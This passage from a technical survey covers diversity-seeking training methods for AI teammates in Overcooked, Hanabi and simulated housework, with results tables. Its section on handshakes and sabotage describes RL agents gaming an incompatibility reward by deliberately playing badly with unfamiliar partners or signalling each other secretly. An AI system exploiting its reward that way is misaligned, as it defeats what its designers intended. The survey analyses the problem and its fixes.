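PECAN also keeps the MEP population but changes how the final agent uses it. The final agent receives an estimate of its partner's skill, based on earlier matches, and trains with partners that act according to randomly weighted averages of the members' policies. Averaging turns differences between members into randomness within a single partner. For example, averaging a cook who always goes left equally with one who always goes right produces a cook who picks a side at random. PECAN still scored higher than MEP when paired with a human proxy and with 15 people, and Lou and colleagues found that it needed both changes to do so.

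The adaptive agents in the table above also estimate the partner's strategy. A network compresses recorded behaviour, and an algorithm groups similar strategies into clusters. During a match, each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and clusters that predict well gain weight. The agent then plays the response it learned for the cluster with the most weight. With the MEP population, adapting in this way raised the score from 437 to 721 in Open and from 336 to 568 in Ring. The single best response still scored higher in Forced Coordination. In tests with 119 people, the adaptive agent scored significantly higher overall than the single best response.

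*Beyond Partner Diversity* argues that variety among partners is not enough for larger teams and long chains of tasks. Its method, Influence-Based Team Steering, keeps a version of MEP's bonus and adds two rewards. The first encourages actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. The second encourages the final agent to move play towards patterns seen in high-scoring teams.

With simulated partners in a kitchen that requires a long chain of handovers, the method outscored MEP by 231.7 to 198.8 with two cooks and by 148.3 to 126.6 with three. In an easier two-cook kitchen, self-play did best, scoring 800.9 to the new method's 775.7. Thirty people also took part, some playing alone with an agent and others in pairs with an agent as the third cook. The method beat MEP by a statistically significant margin in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. Because the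 method keeps MEP's bonus, these gains support adding guidance about teamwork to a varied population, not replacing the variety.

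## Any-Play and Behavior Diversity Play: discriminators for teammates

MEP's members can earn their bonus just by acting randomly. A discriminator doesn't reward random actions, because they carry no information about the code. Several methods for teams therefore add a reward like DIAYN's to the task reward. The team then gets less diversity reward if different codes produce indistinguishable play, and less task reward if they produce distinctive but losing play.

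### Any-Play's two players

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, train two players with different roles. The specializer receives one of N equally likely codes at the start of each game. The accommodator does not receive the code and has to cooperate with whatever style the specializer adopts. An extra output layer on the accommodator's network predicts the code from everything it has observed so far. Both players receive

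R = R_game + λ log q(z|o),

where q(z|o) is the probability that this layer gives to the true code. The discriminator is therefore part of the accommodator, and training it also shapes the memory that the accommodator uses to choose its moves. After training, Lucas and Allen discard the specializer and test only the accommodator.

The formula leaves out DIAYN's constant, −log p(z), so long games can accumulate a larger penalty than short ones. A Hanabi game ends after three wrong plays, so with a very large λ, agents could get more reward by losing quickly. Lucas and Allen restart training with a different λ if the predictions or the game scores don't improve early on.

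The first test of the method was a small game. Player 1 sees either a cat or a dog, and player 2 sees neither. Player 1 can leave for 1 point, send the message 0 or 1, or give up 5 points to lift a curtain and show the animal. Player 2 can then leave for 0.5 points or name the animal, which earns 10 points if correct and loses 10 if wrong. Players who train together can agree that 0 means cat and earn 10. Strangers may have learned opposite meanings, so their best policy is to lift the curtain and earn a net 5.

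Lucas and Allen made player 1 the specializer and chose a λ that prioritized the code over the points. With four codes and four actions, player 1 took a different action for each code, so its messages carried no information about the animal. Player 2 learned to name the animal only when the curtain was up. Every pairing of ten separately trained agents followed the best policy for playing with strangers. With two, three, five or six codes, private conventions returned and some pairings failed.

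The discriminator helped here by breaking a convention. It did not find four ways to win, since two of the codes send a meaningless message and a third leaves the game. With equally likely codes, the team averages (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points in training, compared with 10 for a private convention. The result depends on having exactly as many codes as actions, which has no obvious equivalent in a longer game.

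### Cross-play between different algorithms

The usual cross-play test pairs agents from separate runs of one algorithm. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) calls this a "cheap proxy" for coordination with people. The test cannot detect habits that every run shares. One such habit could be hinting "blue" to mean "play the leftmost card", a Hanabi convention that *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes. According to *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), the field had shifted towards agents that coordinate well only with others trained by the same algorithm.

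Lucas and Allen formalise a broader test, inter-algorithm cross-play, which averages an agent's score over partners from the other algorithms in a pool. Hanabi competitions in 2018 and 2019 had already tested a similar idea in a track for mixed teams, where the winning score was 13.2 out of 25, compared with 20.6 for agents paired with their own copies. Lucas and Allen also cite an experiment in which people disliked playing Hanabi with an agent that had excellent ordinary cross-play scores.

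The Any-Play experiment used 128 agents from nine algorithms and about 41 million two-player games. It tested Any-Play when added to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play algorithm, and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict hidden information. One comparison algorithm, Off-Belief Learning, trains an agent as if all earlier moves had come from a random player, which leads separate runs to the same policy. The last column of the table covers only partners from three algorithms that were not designed for zero-shot coordination, including SAD.

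| Algorithm | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | Partners not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD with prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with prediction and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD with prediction and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

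Off-Belief Learning makes the best case for the new test. Its agents play almost perfectly with each other and very badly with everyone else.

Any-Play has the highest scores in the last two columns, but its contribution is modest. Adding it to a SAD agent that also learns to predict hidden information raises the score by 1.1 points with other algorithms and by 1.5 with partners not designed for strangers. In the third column, prediction alone raises SAD's score from 7.3 to 13.1, while Any-Play alone raises it to 10.3. Even the best agent scores only 7.4 out of 25 in the last column.

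Self-play scores fall by 1.6 to 2.3 points with Any-Play. Some of this loss may be unrelated to diversity, because the test pairs two accommodators, each trained only with a specializer.

The stated errors are at most 0.02 points, but they are small because so many games were played, and they don't capture variation among the 12 trained agents behind each Any-Play score. The results also depend on the pool, where 74 of the 104 agents from earlier work used SAD, the algorithm Any-Play builds on. Lucas and Allen argue that this gave Any-Play no unfair advantage, since SAD does worse in cross-play than the two older algorithms in the pool. They leave open whether the new score predicts which agents people prefer.

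Later researchers have taken up the distinction. Ni and colleagues define zero-shot evaluation with partners from two different learning algorithms, and *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust zero-shot coordination algorithms are to implementation details.

### Two robots in one house

*Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* studies the problem in simulated housework instead of card games. Two robots share a furnished apartment and have to move two objects, for example taking a bowl and a piece of fruit to the dinner table. Each robot receives depth-camera images and the distance and direction to its partner, but isn't told what its partner is doing. The attempt fails if the robots collide or take more than 750 steps.

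The paper's method, Behavior Diversity Play (BDP), has two stages. In the first, a single policy controls both robots and gives each one its own code, drawn from eight. It maximises

J + α ( E[log q(z|τ)] + H(a|o,z) ),

where J is the team's task reward, τ is a robot's history of states, and H(a|o,z) is DIAYN's bonus for acting randomly within a code. In the second stage, this policy stays fixed, and a new policy, the coordinator, learns to work with all eight codes without being told which one is in force.

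The discriminator is meant to use state histories because different actions can have the same result. In practice, though, it receives the robot's position and its actions over the last 40 steps. It gives no reward during the first 10% of the time limit, when the codes are hard to tell apart.

At test time, the coordinator worked in new apartment layouts with 11 unfamiliar partners. Eight were trained robots and three followed fixed scripts, including one that did nothing. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

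| Method | Set Table | Tidy House | Prepare Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play population | 18.0 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| Population-based training | 30.3 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 37.5 | 34.1 | 30.0 |
| TrajeDi, without its discount | 32.5 | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| Behavior Diversity Play | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.9 |

The paper's main result is 35% higher success and 32% higher efficiency. The first figure is the average relative gain over population-based training, which pairs randomly initialised policies with one another, and it corresponds to about 15 percentage points. The gain over the best earlier method in each task is about 11 points on average, but only 3 in Tidy House, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

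The 32% has a different baseline. It matches the average saving in steps compared with one robot working alone, across three tasks with savings of 19%, 32% and 44%. Population-based training saves an average of 11% by the same measure, so the advantage over that method is about 21 percentage points.

### Were the earlier partners diverse?

The BDP paper argues that earlier methods failed because their practice partners behaved alike. To check this in Tidy House, the researchers recorded which parts of the task the coordinator completed with each partner. After population-based training, it usually moved the first object, which implies that its practice partners had favoured the second. After BDP, it was almost equally likely to do any part, and it adjusted its share of the work to suit unfamiliar partners.

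This evidence concerns the division of labour, which matters to a partner, but it is indirect because the partners' habits are inferred from the coordinator's behaviour. The published comparison also covers only one earlier method in one task. Teiletche and colleagues report a similar problem in Overcooked, where most members of self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations concentrated on fetching onions.

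The Set Table experiments also separate the effect of the discriminator from that of sharing a network. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| How the partners share a network | Unfamiliar partners, no discriminator | Unfamiliar partners, with discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| One policy with eight codes | 22.9 | 46.4 |
| Eight policies with a shared visual network | 33.2 | 33.4 |
| Eight separate networks | 30.3 | 26.8 |

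The discriminator doubles the coordinator's success rate with unfamiliar partners when the practice partners share one policy, but does not help when they have separate ones. Without it, the shared policy does worse than separate networks, as one would expect if most codes produced the same behaviour. The coordinator trained with a shared policy and no discriminator still succeeded 77.2% of the time with its own practice partners, slightly more than the full method's 74.8%, so an evaluation limited to those partners would have favoured it despite its poor results with unfamiliar ones.

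### A coach and its players

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a discriminator for another purpose. Its coach sees the whole map, while each player sees only its surroundings. Every four steps, the coach sends each player a strategy vector, a list of numbers that the player uses as an extra input until the next message. The coach chooses this vector to suit the situation instead of drawing it at random.

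Training adds a lower bound on the mutual information between the vector z and the player's later observations and actions ζ, given the state s in which the coach sent it:

I(z;ζ|s) ≥ E[log q(z|ζ,s)] + H(z|s).

The first term is high when the player's behaviour reveals the instruction. The second discourages the coach from always sending the same vector in a given state. Liu and colleagues give the first term ten times the weight of the second.

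They tested these terms in a game where two to four players with different skills collect coloured resources and catch an invader. In training curves averaged over five runs, the team did better with the terms than without them. Without them, it learned about as well as a team with no coach whose players could all see the whole map. In a later test with five-player teams, the full method scored 175.6 against 157.4 for the team with the full view, but that test did not include a version without the information terms.

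The ablation suggests that players benefit from following their instructions consistently. It does not show that different vectors produce different strategies, and the team can succeed even if they don't. The vectors could simply specify which resource each player collects.

The advantage did not carry over to a harder game in a competitor's test. In *Hierarchical Strategies for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ibrahim and Fayad (2022) ran the coach method on full football matches. It won 67.9% of them, while QMIX, a standard team algorithm without a coach, won 68.7%. Their own method won 95.6%. It also uses strategy vectors and mutual information, but it adds predictions of the players' future movements, so its result cannot be attributed to the information terms alone.

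### ScaPT: many partners in one network

Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, build a population from one network with several small decision modules. The modules share the layers that process observations and memory, so an extra partner costs little. The module's number, U, serves as the code. Their method, ScaPT, aims to maximise

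I(A;U|H),

the information that an action A gives about the module when the history H is already known. If all modules are equally likely given the history, this is MEP's bonus without the part that rewards each member's own randomness.

ScaPT trains its modules without a discriminator. When one module takes an action, training lowers the value that every other module assigns to that action in the same situation. If the modules output probabilities instead of values, this penalises the expected number of other modules that would choose the same action.

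Over a whole match, the exact information totals at most log K for K modules, and further actions add nothing once the history has identified the module. The substitute does not account for how well the history already identifies the module, so it keeps rewarding differences between modules until the match ends.

In two-player Hanabi with a diversity weight of zero, the probability that different modules choose the same action quickly rose to 1, even though training scores were high. This is direct evidence that partners in a shared network can become copies of one another. A weight of 1 kept the modules different. Raising the weight to 10 made them no more diverse and lowered their scores with each other.

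The benefit over other diversity rewards is less clear. When each method used five partners, and TrajeDi and MEP also ran on the shared network, the final agents scored as follows. The second column gives scores with 40 partners from algorithms that were not designed for playing with strangers.

| Method | Same algorithm | Partners not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 15.95 ± 2.47 | 14.13 ± 3.20 |
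| MEP | 20.09 ± 0.69 | 15.64 ± 3.02 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 ± 0.40 | 15.95 ± 3.05 |

ScaPT's lead over MEP in the second column is one tenth the size of the stated error. These scores can't be compared with Any-Play's 7.4 because they were measured with a different pool of partners.

The larger gains come from fitting more partners into memory. In five-player Hanabi on a limited server, ScaPT scored 11.39, compared with 6.69 for MEP and 4.22 for TrajeDi. However, MEP and TrajeDi could each fit only one partner on the server, so neither could train a diverse set. When all three methods used the shared network with eight partners, MEP reached 10.48 and TrajeDi 9.86. Increasing the number of partners to 15 lowered all three scores.

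### Recognisable without a new strategy

All four methods reward differences that a partner might have no reason to care about. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Method | What identifies the code | A difference that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Any-Play | Everything the accommodator has observed in the game | Discarding the leftmost or the rightmost of several unknown cards |
| Behavior Diversity Play | The robot's position and its last 40 steps of actions | Turning on the spot before fetching the same bowl |
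| Coach and players | The starting state and the player's observations and actions until the next message | Braking briefly on the way to the same resource |
| ScaPT | The action chosen in a given situation | Discarding a different useless card |

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards and at first knows nothing about them. The positions of the specializer's first two discards allow 25 combinations, enough to signal which of 16 codes it has. Because the accommodator remembers these discards, the signal can earn the diversity reward for the rest of the game. The specializer could then play the same way whatever its code, and the accommodator would have learned to read a signal that no unfamiliar partner uses. ScaPT gives less reward for a single early signal because it compares the modules again in every later situation. But it also penalises modules for choosing the same move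 when only one move is sensible.

The household robots could also signal their codes with little loss of reward. With eight codes, the reward for being recognised is at most log 8 = 2.08 nats, or 0.021 after BDP's weight of 0.01. Suppose the robot receives this reward at every step. Two steps of turning left, turning right or pausing allow nine combinations, enough for all eight codes, and lose 0.02 in time penalties. The robot could then gain up to 0.83 over the next 40 steps. Choosing a different object first loses no reward, which may explain why the robots learned to divide the work in different ways. But with only two objects to move, they probably also need to vary their route or timing to make eight codes recognisable.

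A final agent that can coordinate with many partners may not have learned to recognise their strategies. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trained a cooperator with a varied population and had it predict the next state of the game. This improved coordination, but the cooperator's internal representation captured only its partner's broad skill level, not what that partner intended to do.

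## LIPO, ADVERSITY and CoMeDi: strategies that do not work together

A household robot that turns on the spot before fetching a bowl is easy to recognise, but its partner doesn't need to change anything. Several methods published since 2023 disregard such differences by comparing strategies on the team's score. They treat two strategies as different if the score drops when one partner follows each, even if the movements look alike, and as the same otherwise.

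### The objective

To find a new policy π that differs from an earlier policy π_old, training maximises

J(π, π) − λ J(π, π_old).

The first term is the self-play score, and the second penalizes the cross-play score with weight λ. A good new policy therefore plays well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier policy.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They earn 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. Each driver can also flash the headlights first, which has no effect on the score. The earlier policy keeps left and never flashes. The table compares three candidates for the new policy, with λ = 0.5.

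| New policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective | Divergence between trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps left, never flashes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keeps left, always flashes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Keeps right, never flashes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.693 |

TrajeDi's diversity term rewards flashing the headlights as much as changing sides. The new objective gives no reward for flashing the headlights or for randomness. A policy that picks a side by coin flip scores 0.5 in both self-play and cross-play, so its objective value is only 0.25.

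The weight λ sets how much reward the designer will give up for diversity. If the reward for keeping right were only 0.6, that policy would score 0.6 and a second left-hand policy would score 1 − λ, so training would choose keeping right only if λ exceeded 0.4.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give a reason for using this particular difference. Imagine a library of policies from which a program always picks the one that works best with its current partner. Adding π to the library raises the expected score by at least

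p(π) [ J(π, π) − max J(π, π_old) ],

where the maximum is over the policies already in the library and p(π) is the probability of meeting a partner who plays like π. The part in brackets is the objective with λ = 1, applied to the most compatible earlier policy. Training leaves out p(π), so a policy can score highly even if no real partner would ever play that way.

### LIPO

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul presented LIPO in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (2023). According to Cui and colleagues, LIPO raises self-play scores, lowers cross-play scores within a pool, and optimises a lower bound on variation.

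The argument for using incompatibility is that if two policies act almost alike, swapping one for the other should hardly change a team's score. Suppose that rewards are never negative and that the new policy gives every action at least 99% of the probability that the old one gives it. After the swap, any ten-step match is at least 0.99^10, or about 90%, as likely as before, so the team keeps at least 90% of its score. A larger drop proves that the policies act differently. But two policies can act very differently and still work well together, so a small drop does not prove that they act alike.

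The lower bound on variation, a mutual-information term, addresses that gap by encouraging each member of the population to carry out its own convention in several ways. In the road game, a left-hand driver could flash under one code and not under another. The differences between conventions come from the cross-play penalty.

Sarkar and colleagues say that LIPO's comparisons with MAVEN and TrajeDi gave results similar to their comparison with ADAP, a method that rewards differences between action probabilities. In their game Blind Bandits, two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. One reward requires only that the first player starts with left and the second ends with left. Of the 64 possible sequences, 16 earn this reward, and all the strategies that lead to it are compatible. The other reward requires one exact sequence. In ten runs, both of ADAP's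 policies almost always settled on the easier reward, which they could reach by different sequences. With a cross-play penalty, the second policy consistently found the reward that required the exact sequence.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) more recently compared LIPO with MEP, the method that rewards entropy, in three games: matching a partner's action over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and building an object with a sequence of tools. Each game had three versions, in which the rewards for the different conventions were all equal, partly different or all different. With partners that each followed one fixed convention, LIPO's final agent scored higher than MEP's in six of the nine versions. In the landmark game with equal rewards, for example, it scored 90.6 and MEP's scored 52.1.

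However, MEP beat LIPO in seven of the nine versions when partners could adapt to several conventions. Fictitious Co-Play, which has no diversity reward, also beat LIPO in seven of the nine versions when partners were fixed. These scores measure how well each population prepared a final agent, which depends on more than the number of conventions in the population.

### Handshakes and sabotage

A policy can also earn a low cross-play score by playing badly on purpose. In the road game, a new policy could flash its headlights, keep left if the other car flashes too, and otherwise stop across the road. It scores 1 with its own copy and 0 with the earlier policy, so it gets the same objective value as a policy that really drives on the right. But it still drives on the left like the earlier policy, except that it refuses to cooperate with cars that don't flash.

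Sarkar and colleagues call the identifying signal a handshake. In their Overcooked example, one cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the match. A copy of the same policy picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If nobody picks it up, the first cook treats its partner as a different policy and sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing until the end. The handshake takes a few seconds, so the self-play score barely falls.

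No ordinary partner plays this way, so p(π) is close to zero and the policy adds almost nothing to the library. A final agent that practised with it would learn to tolerate sabotage or imitate a secret signal.

Cui and colleagues measured the problem in two-player Hanabi. They trained new agents to be incompatible with four existing ones: Rank Bot, which prefers hints about numbers; Color Bot, which prefers hints about colours; Clone Bot, which imitates recorded human games; and an agent trained with Off-Belief Learning. Their baseline was a simpler version of LIPO. In 75% of training games, the new agent played with a copy of itself, and in the other 25% it played with the existing agent and every reward changed sign.

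The baseline agents often played cards that they knew could not be played, so they were less successful than their scores first suggested. They scored about 23.9 out of 25 in self-play and at most 0.01 with the agents they had trained against, but three wrong plays end a game with a score of zero. With the existing agents, they knowingly played an unplayable card between 1.14 and 2.36 times per game, compared with 0.057 times for an ordinary Off-Belief Learning agent in self-play. They did so 1.57 times per game even with agents that had played no part in their training.

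The lowest figure, 1.14 with Color Bot, does not indicate better behaviour. A colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable. This version of the baseline played cards it had no information about, and the strict count excluded those plays.

### ADVERSITY: hiding who the partner is

The baseline can sabotage because the partner stays the same throughout each training game. Once the agent has identified that partner, it can predict whether points will count for or against it. Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, removes this clue by choosing the partner again at every turn.

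The program calculates the reward for each move in a hypothetical game that branches off from the real one.

1. The agent makes its move after seeing the real history of the game.
2. With probability λ, the program draws a set of hidden cards on the assumption that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. The existing agent replies to the move, and any points count as negative.
3. Otherwise, the program draws the cards on the assumption that a policy from the previous stage of training made the earlier moves. A copy of the new agent replies, and points count as usual.
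4. The real game continues undisturbed to the next turn.

The agent sees the same history whether its partner is a copy of itself or an existing agent, so it can't play badly only with the existing agent. Playing a card that it knows to be useless would also hurt its score with a copy. It can still gain by choosing moves that its copy interprets correctly and the existing agent misreads.

Training has seven stages. The first discourages arbitrary signals by treating earlier moves as random, as in Off-Belief Learning. The probability λ starts at 0.25 and falls to zero by the fifth stage, so the last stages have no penalty for compatibility. The final agents still remain largely incompatible with the ones they trained against.

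The table compares the two methods, with three training runs for each existing agent. The last two columns give the average score when new agents from separate runs play together.

| Existing agent | Known bad plays, baseline | Known bad plays, ADVERSITY | Separate runs, baseline | Separate runs, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Color Bot | 1.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
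| Clone Bot | 2.17 | 0.05 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 2.04 | 0.09 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

ADVERSITY's agents scored about 24 in self-play, so the new conventions barely lowered their scores. When paired with the agents they had trained against, they averaged between 1.9 and 9.1 points. Those scores are higher than the baseline's, but sabotage no longer explains why they are low.

The agents' play supports this reading. ADVERSITY's agents trained against Rank Bot consistently used colour hints to mark playable cards. One of them scored about 20 with Color Bot and with the Off-Belief Learning agent, while the corresponding baseline agent scored about 1 or less with each. Failing with one partner but succeeding with others is much better evidence of a convention than failing with everybody.

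This is strong evidence about the baseline but more indirect evidence about LIPO, because Cui and colleagues didn't test the full method. ADVERSITY also requires a lot of computation, which makes it hard to produce a large population. And it needs a game with hidden information, because its hypothetical games work by changing what the agent can't see.

### CoMeDi: starting from a mixed team's position

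Everyone in Overcooked can see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing hidden to reinterpret. If a plate is still lying in an odd place, no alternative set of hidden facts would make that look like self-play. Sarkar and colleagues therefore make such situations part of self-play. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another, each to maximise

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*) + β J_M(π, π*),

where π* is the most compatible earlier policy and J_M is the score in what they call mixed-play. A mixed-play match has two phases. Up to a randomly chosen moment, both players' actions come at random from either π or π*, and none of these steps count for training. After that, both players follow π, and the rewards count as usual.

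Under mixed-play, an agent that finds the plate untouched can no longer conclude that it is with a stranger, because it may be in the second phase, where sabotage would lower its own score.

If the random phase in the road game covers the flashing of headlights, each car flashes half the time, and both flash in a quarter of matches. The saboteur cooperates only in that quarter, so it scores 0.25 in mixed-play. A right-hand driver ignores the headlights and scores 1. The two policies were tied before, so any β above zero now favours the right-hand driver.

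Sarkar and colleagues tested the idea in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions and move at the same time, twice. On each turn, both must move one or two places, and they score a point if they land on the same position, so the maximum score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The first convention scored 2.0 in self-play and resembled a hand-written player that breaks ties by going right. The second should therefore suit a player that breaks ties by going left. The table shows how the second convention changed with β.

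| β | Self-play | Cross-play with the first convention | Cross-play matches with a step off the line | Score with the left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the policy had the lowest cross-play score and so would have looked the most different, but it also did worst in self-play and with the left-leaning player. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 removed the sabotage and produced a perfect convention. A weight of 1 overcorrected, and 24% of cross-play matches reached the perfect score of 2. The designer therefore still has to tune this weight, β.

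Mixed-play has a known loophole because it relies on repeated handshakes reducing the reward. If the two drivers could flash again just before choosing a side, they could re-identify each other after the random phase without losing any reward. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this for any game where signals carry no penalty, and suggest removing the signals or penalizing their use.

### Twenty-five people in the kitchen

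For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained three populations of eight agents, one with ADAP, one with the cross-play penalty alone, and one with CoMeDi. For each population, they then trained a final agent to score well with a copy of itself while imitating all eight members. They trained a fourth agent with ordinary self-play. Twenty-five people played two 40-second rounds with every agent in each of two kitchens. The last column gives the number of dishes each agent served with a copy of itself in Coordination Ring.

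| Final agent | With people, Coordination Ring | With people, Cramped Room | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 | 3.47 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 | 1.90 |
| Cross-play penalty alone | 2.48 | 4.28 | 3.06 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 | 5.36 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant in both kitchens, and participants rated it highest on every survey question about Coordination Ring. The paper also claims better-than-human performance there, because people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. That comparison is weaker because the 3.25 comes from a separate group of eight people who played in person, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.045).

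CoMeDi's lead may not come only from better conventions, because its agent also performed best when paired with its own copy. In Coordination Ring, all eight members of CoMeDi's population averaged between 4.92 and 5.99 dishes, compared with 2.75 to 4.56 for the cross-play penalty alone and 0 to 4.97 for ADAP. Mixed-play may have helped as much by teaching the members to recover from odd situations as by making their strategies genuinely different.

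The researchers checked whether people used different conventions. In Coordination Ring, a classifier matched 2,349 of 5,000 recorded situations to one of eight conventions with more than 50% confidence. Half of these matched the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed that convention, three followed the eighth and two the third. Three of the eight conventions matched almost nothing people did. In Cramped Room, most people followed the fifth convention and eight followed the second. People therefore use different conventions, but incompatibility alone does not identify which ones they use.

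The final agent had no memory, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke an established flow. In Cramped Room, it could also stand holding an onion while waiting for the person to fetch a plate, because no convention had required it to put the onion down.

Sriraman and colleagues later trained an agent with memory as a best response to CoMeDi's population. When paired with fixed partners, this agent scored lower than one trained with LIPO's population in six of their nine game versions, so preventing sabotage did not reliably produce better practice partners.

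### Different best responses

LIPO and CoMeDi judge a policy by how well it works with a copy of itself. But some good teammates need a partner who does something else, such as a cook who only chops and relies on someone else to serve. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2023) therefore train a separate best response for each teammate. They call the difference between two teammates superficial if the same best response suits both.

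Let C_ij be the score when teammate i plays with the best response to teammate j. Their measure, BRDiv, adds up three things:

BRDiv = Σᵢ C_ii + Σ (C_ii − C_ij) + Σ (C_ii − C_ji),

where the second and third sums run over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first sum requires every teammate to do well with its own best response. The other two reward a loss when the pairs are mixed. In the road game, one left-hand and one right-hand driver score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while two left-hand drivers score 2 + 0 + 0 = 2, whatever they do with their headlights.

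Rahman and colleagues compared BRDiv with Any-Play, with training that had no diversity reward, and with TrajeDi at five values of its action discount. In one game, two players had to meet in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid. BRDiv consistently produced teammates for all four corners, whereas the other methods sometimes produced several teammates that went to the same corner. In another game, the players collected three objects together, and BRDiv's teammates collected them in different orders. In both games, agents that practised with BRDiv's teammates scored highest overall with unfamiliar partners, whichever of the five discounts TrajeDi used.

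In a cooking game, BRDiv did worse than the other methods when paired with hand-written partners, many of which could do only part of the job. The teammates BRDiv generated for training were all competent, so the final agent had no practice with weak ones. Fictitious Co-Play provides that practice by including saved early versions of its partners. BRDiv also has no safeguard against sabotage, because C_ij is low whether a mixed pair follows different strategies or one player refuses to help.

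### Conventions as groups of compatible policies

A score can also sort policies that already exist. In a workshop version of *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman and colleagues define conventions with two margins, ε and δ, where δ is larger. Two policies in the same convention must satisfy

J(π, π′) ≥ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − ε,

and two policies in different conventions must satisfy

J(π, π′) ≤ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − δ.

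Cui and colleagues' Hanabi scores illustrate the definition, with margins of 3 points for the same convention and 10 for different ones. Color Bot and the Off-Belief Learning agent each score about 24.3 alone and about 22.5 together, a loss of less than 2 points, so they could share a convention. Rank Bot and Color Bot score less than 5 together, so they have different conventions. Clone Bot scores 20.8 in self-play and about 14 with Color Bot. That loss of nearly 7 points falls between the two margins, so the definition doesn't classify the pair.

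Adaptive policies don't fit either, because a driver who copies whatever side the oncoming car takes is compatible with both left-hand and right-hand drivers, who are incompatible with each other. Sriraman and colleagues warned that real populations may not divide neatly, and their later version drops the margins. It allows conventions to overlap in principle, and in practice it groups policies that score similarly with the same partners.

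The population in that version comes from ordinary self-play, with no penalty for compatibility, so low scores between its members can't come from a reward for sabotage. The program uses the groups to train partners that can follow some conventions but not others, and then trains a final agent with both fixed and adaptive partners. The agent learns to try a higher-scoring convention first and to switch to its partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow.

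In the tool game, with a different reward for each convention, this agent scored 53.7 with partners that could adapt, compared with 14.5 for the best earlier method. With rigid partners, the extra attempts lowered its score only slightly. In the action-matching game with different rewards, for instance, it scored 36.6, compared with 37.4 for the best method.

### Differences that the score leaves out

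Payoff-based criteria ignore differences in style that don't lower the payoff when strategies are paired. In a spacious kitchen, for example, one cook might serve each soup as soon as it is ready, while another fills every pot before serving any. If each adjusts easily to the other, mixed pairs earn as much as matched ones, and the objective treats the second style as a copy of the first. Leaving out the second style matters little if the strategies are only needed as practice partners, but it is a problem for a game designer who wants teammates with different characters.

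LIPO's mutual-information term can bring back such styles, but also the flashing headlights. Sriraman and colleagues list their reliance on cross-play scores as a limitation and suggest adding trajectory information, which would raise the same problem.

The score can also make arbitrary differences look large. In *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), Hammond, Craggs and colleagues use a game in which two players earn a point if they pull the same one of ten identical levers. Any two different levers are fully incompatible choices, although a person might describe all ten as one strategy with ten labels. Hammond and colleagues use this symmetry by relabelling what an agent sees and does during training, for example by swapping the card colours in Hanabi. Each existing partner then appears to follow many conventions. The method has no cross-play penalty, so it gives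 agents no incentive for sabotage. It raised scores with unfamiliar Hanabi partners by up to 17%.

This objective also applies only to tasks with a partner. A robot working alone has no cross-play score, so the objective can't help it learn a second route to use when something blocks the first.

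## SMERL, DOMiNO and DGPO: diversity without giving up winning

A robot that works alone has no cross-play score, so the designer has to reward visible differences instead. Simply adding that reward to the task reward can give a policy that fails at the task a higher total than one that succeeds. SMERL, DOMiNO and DGPO try to prevent this by setting a minimum for the task reward.

### How a summed reward can favour losing

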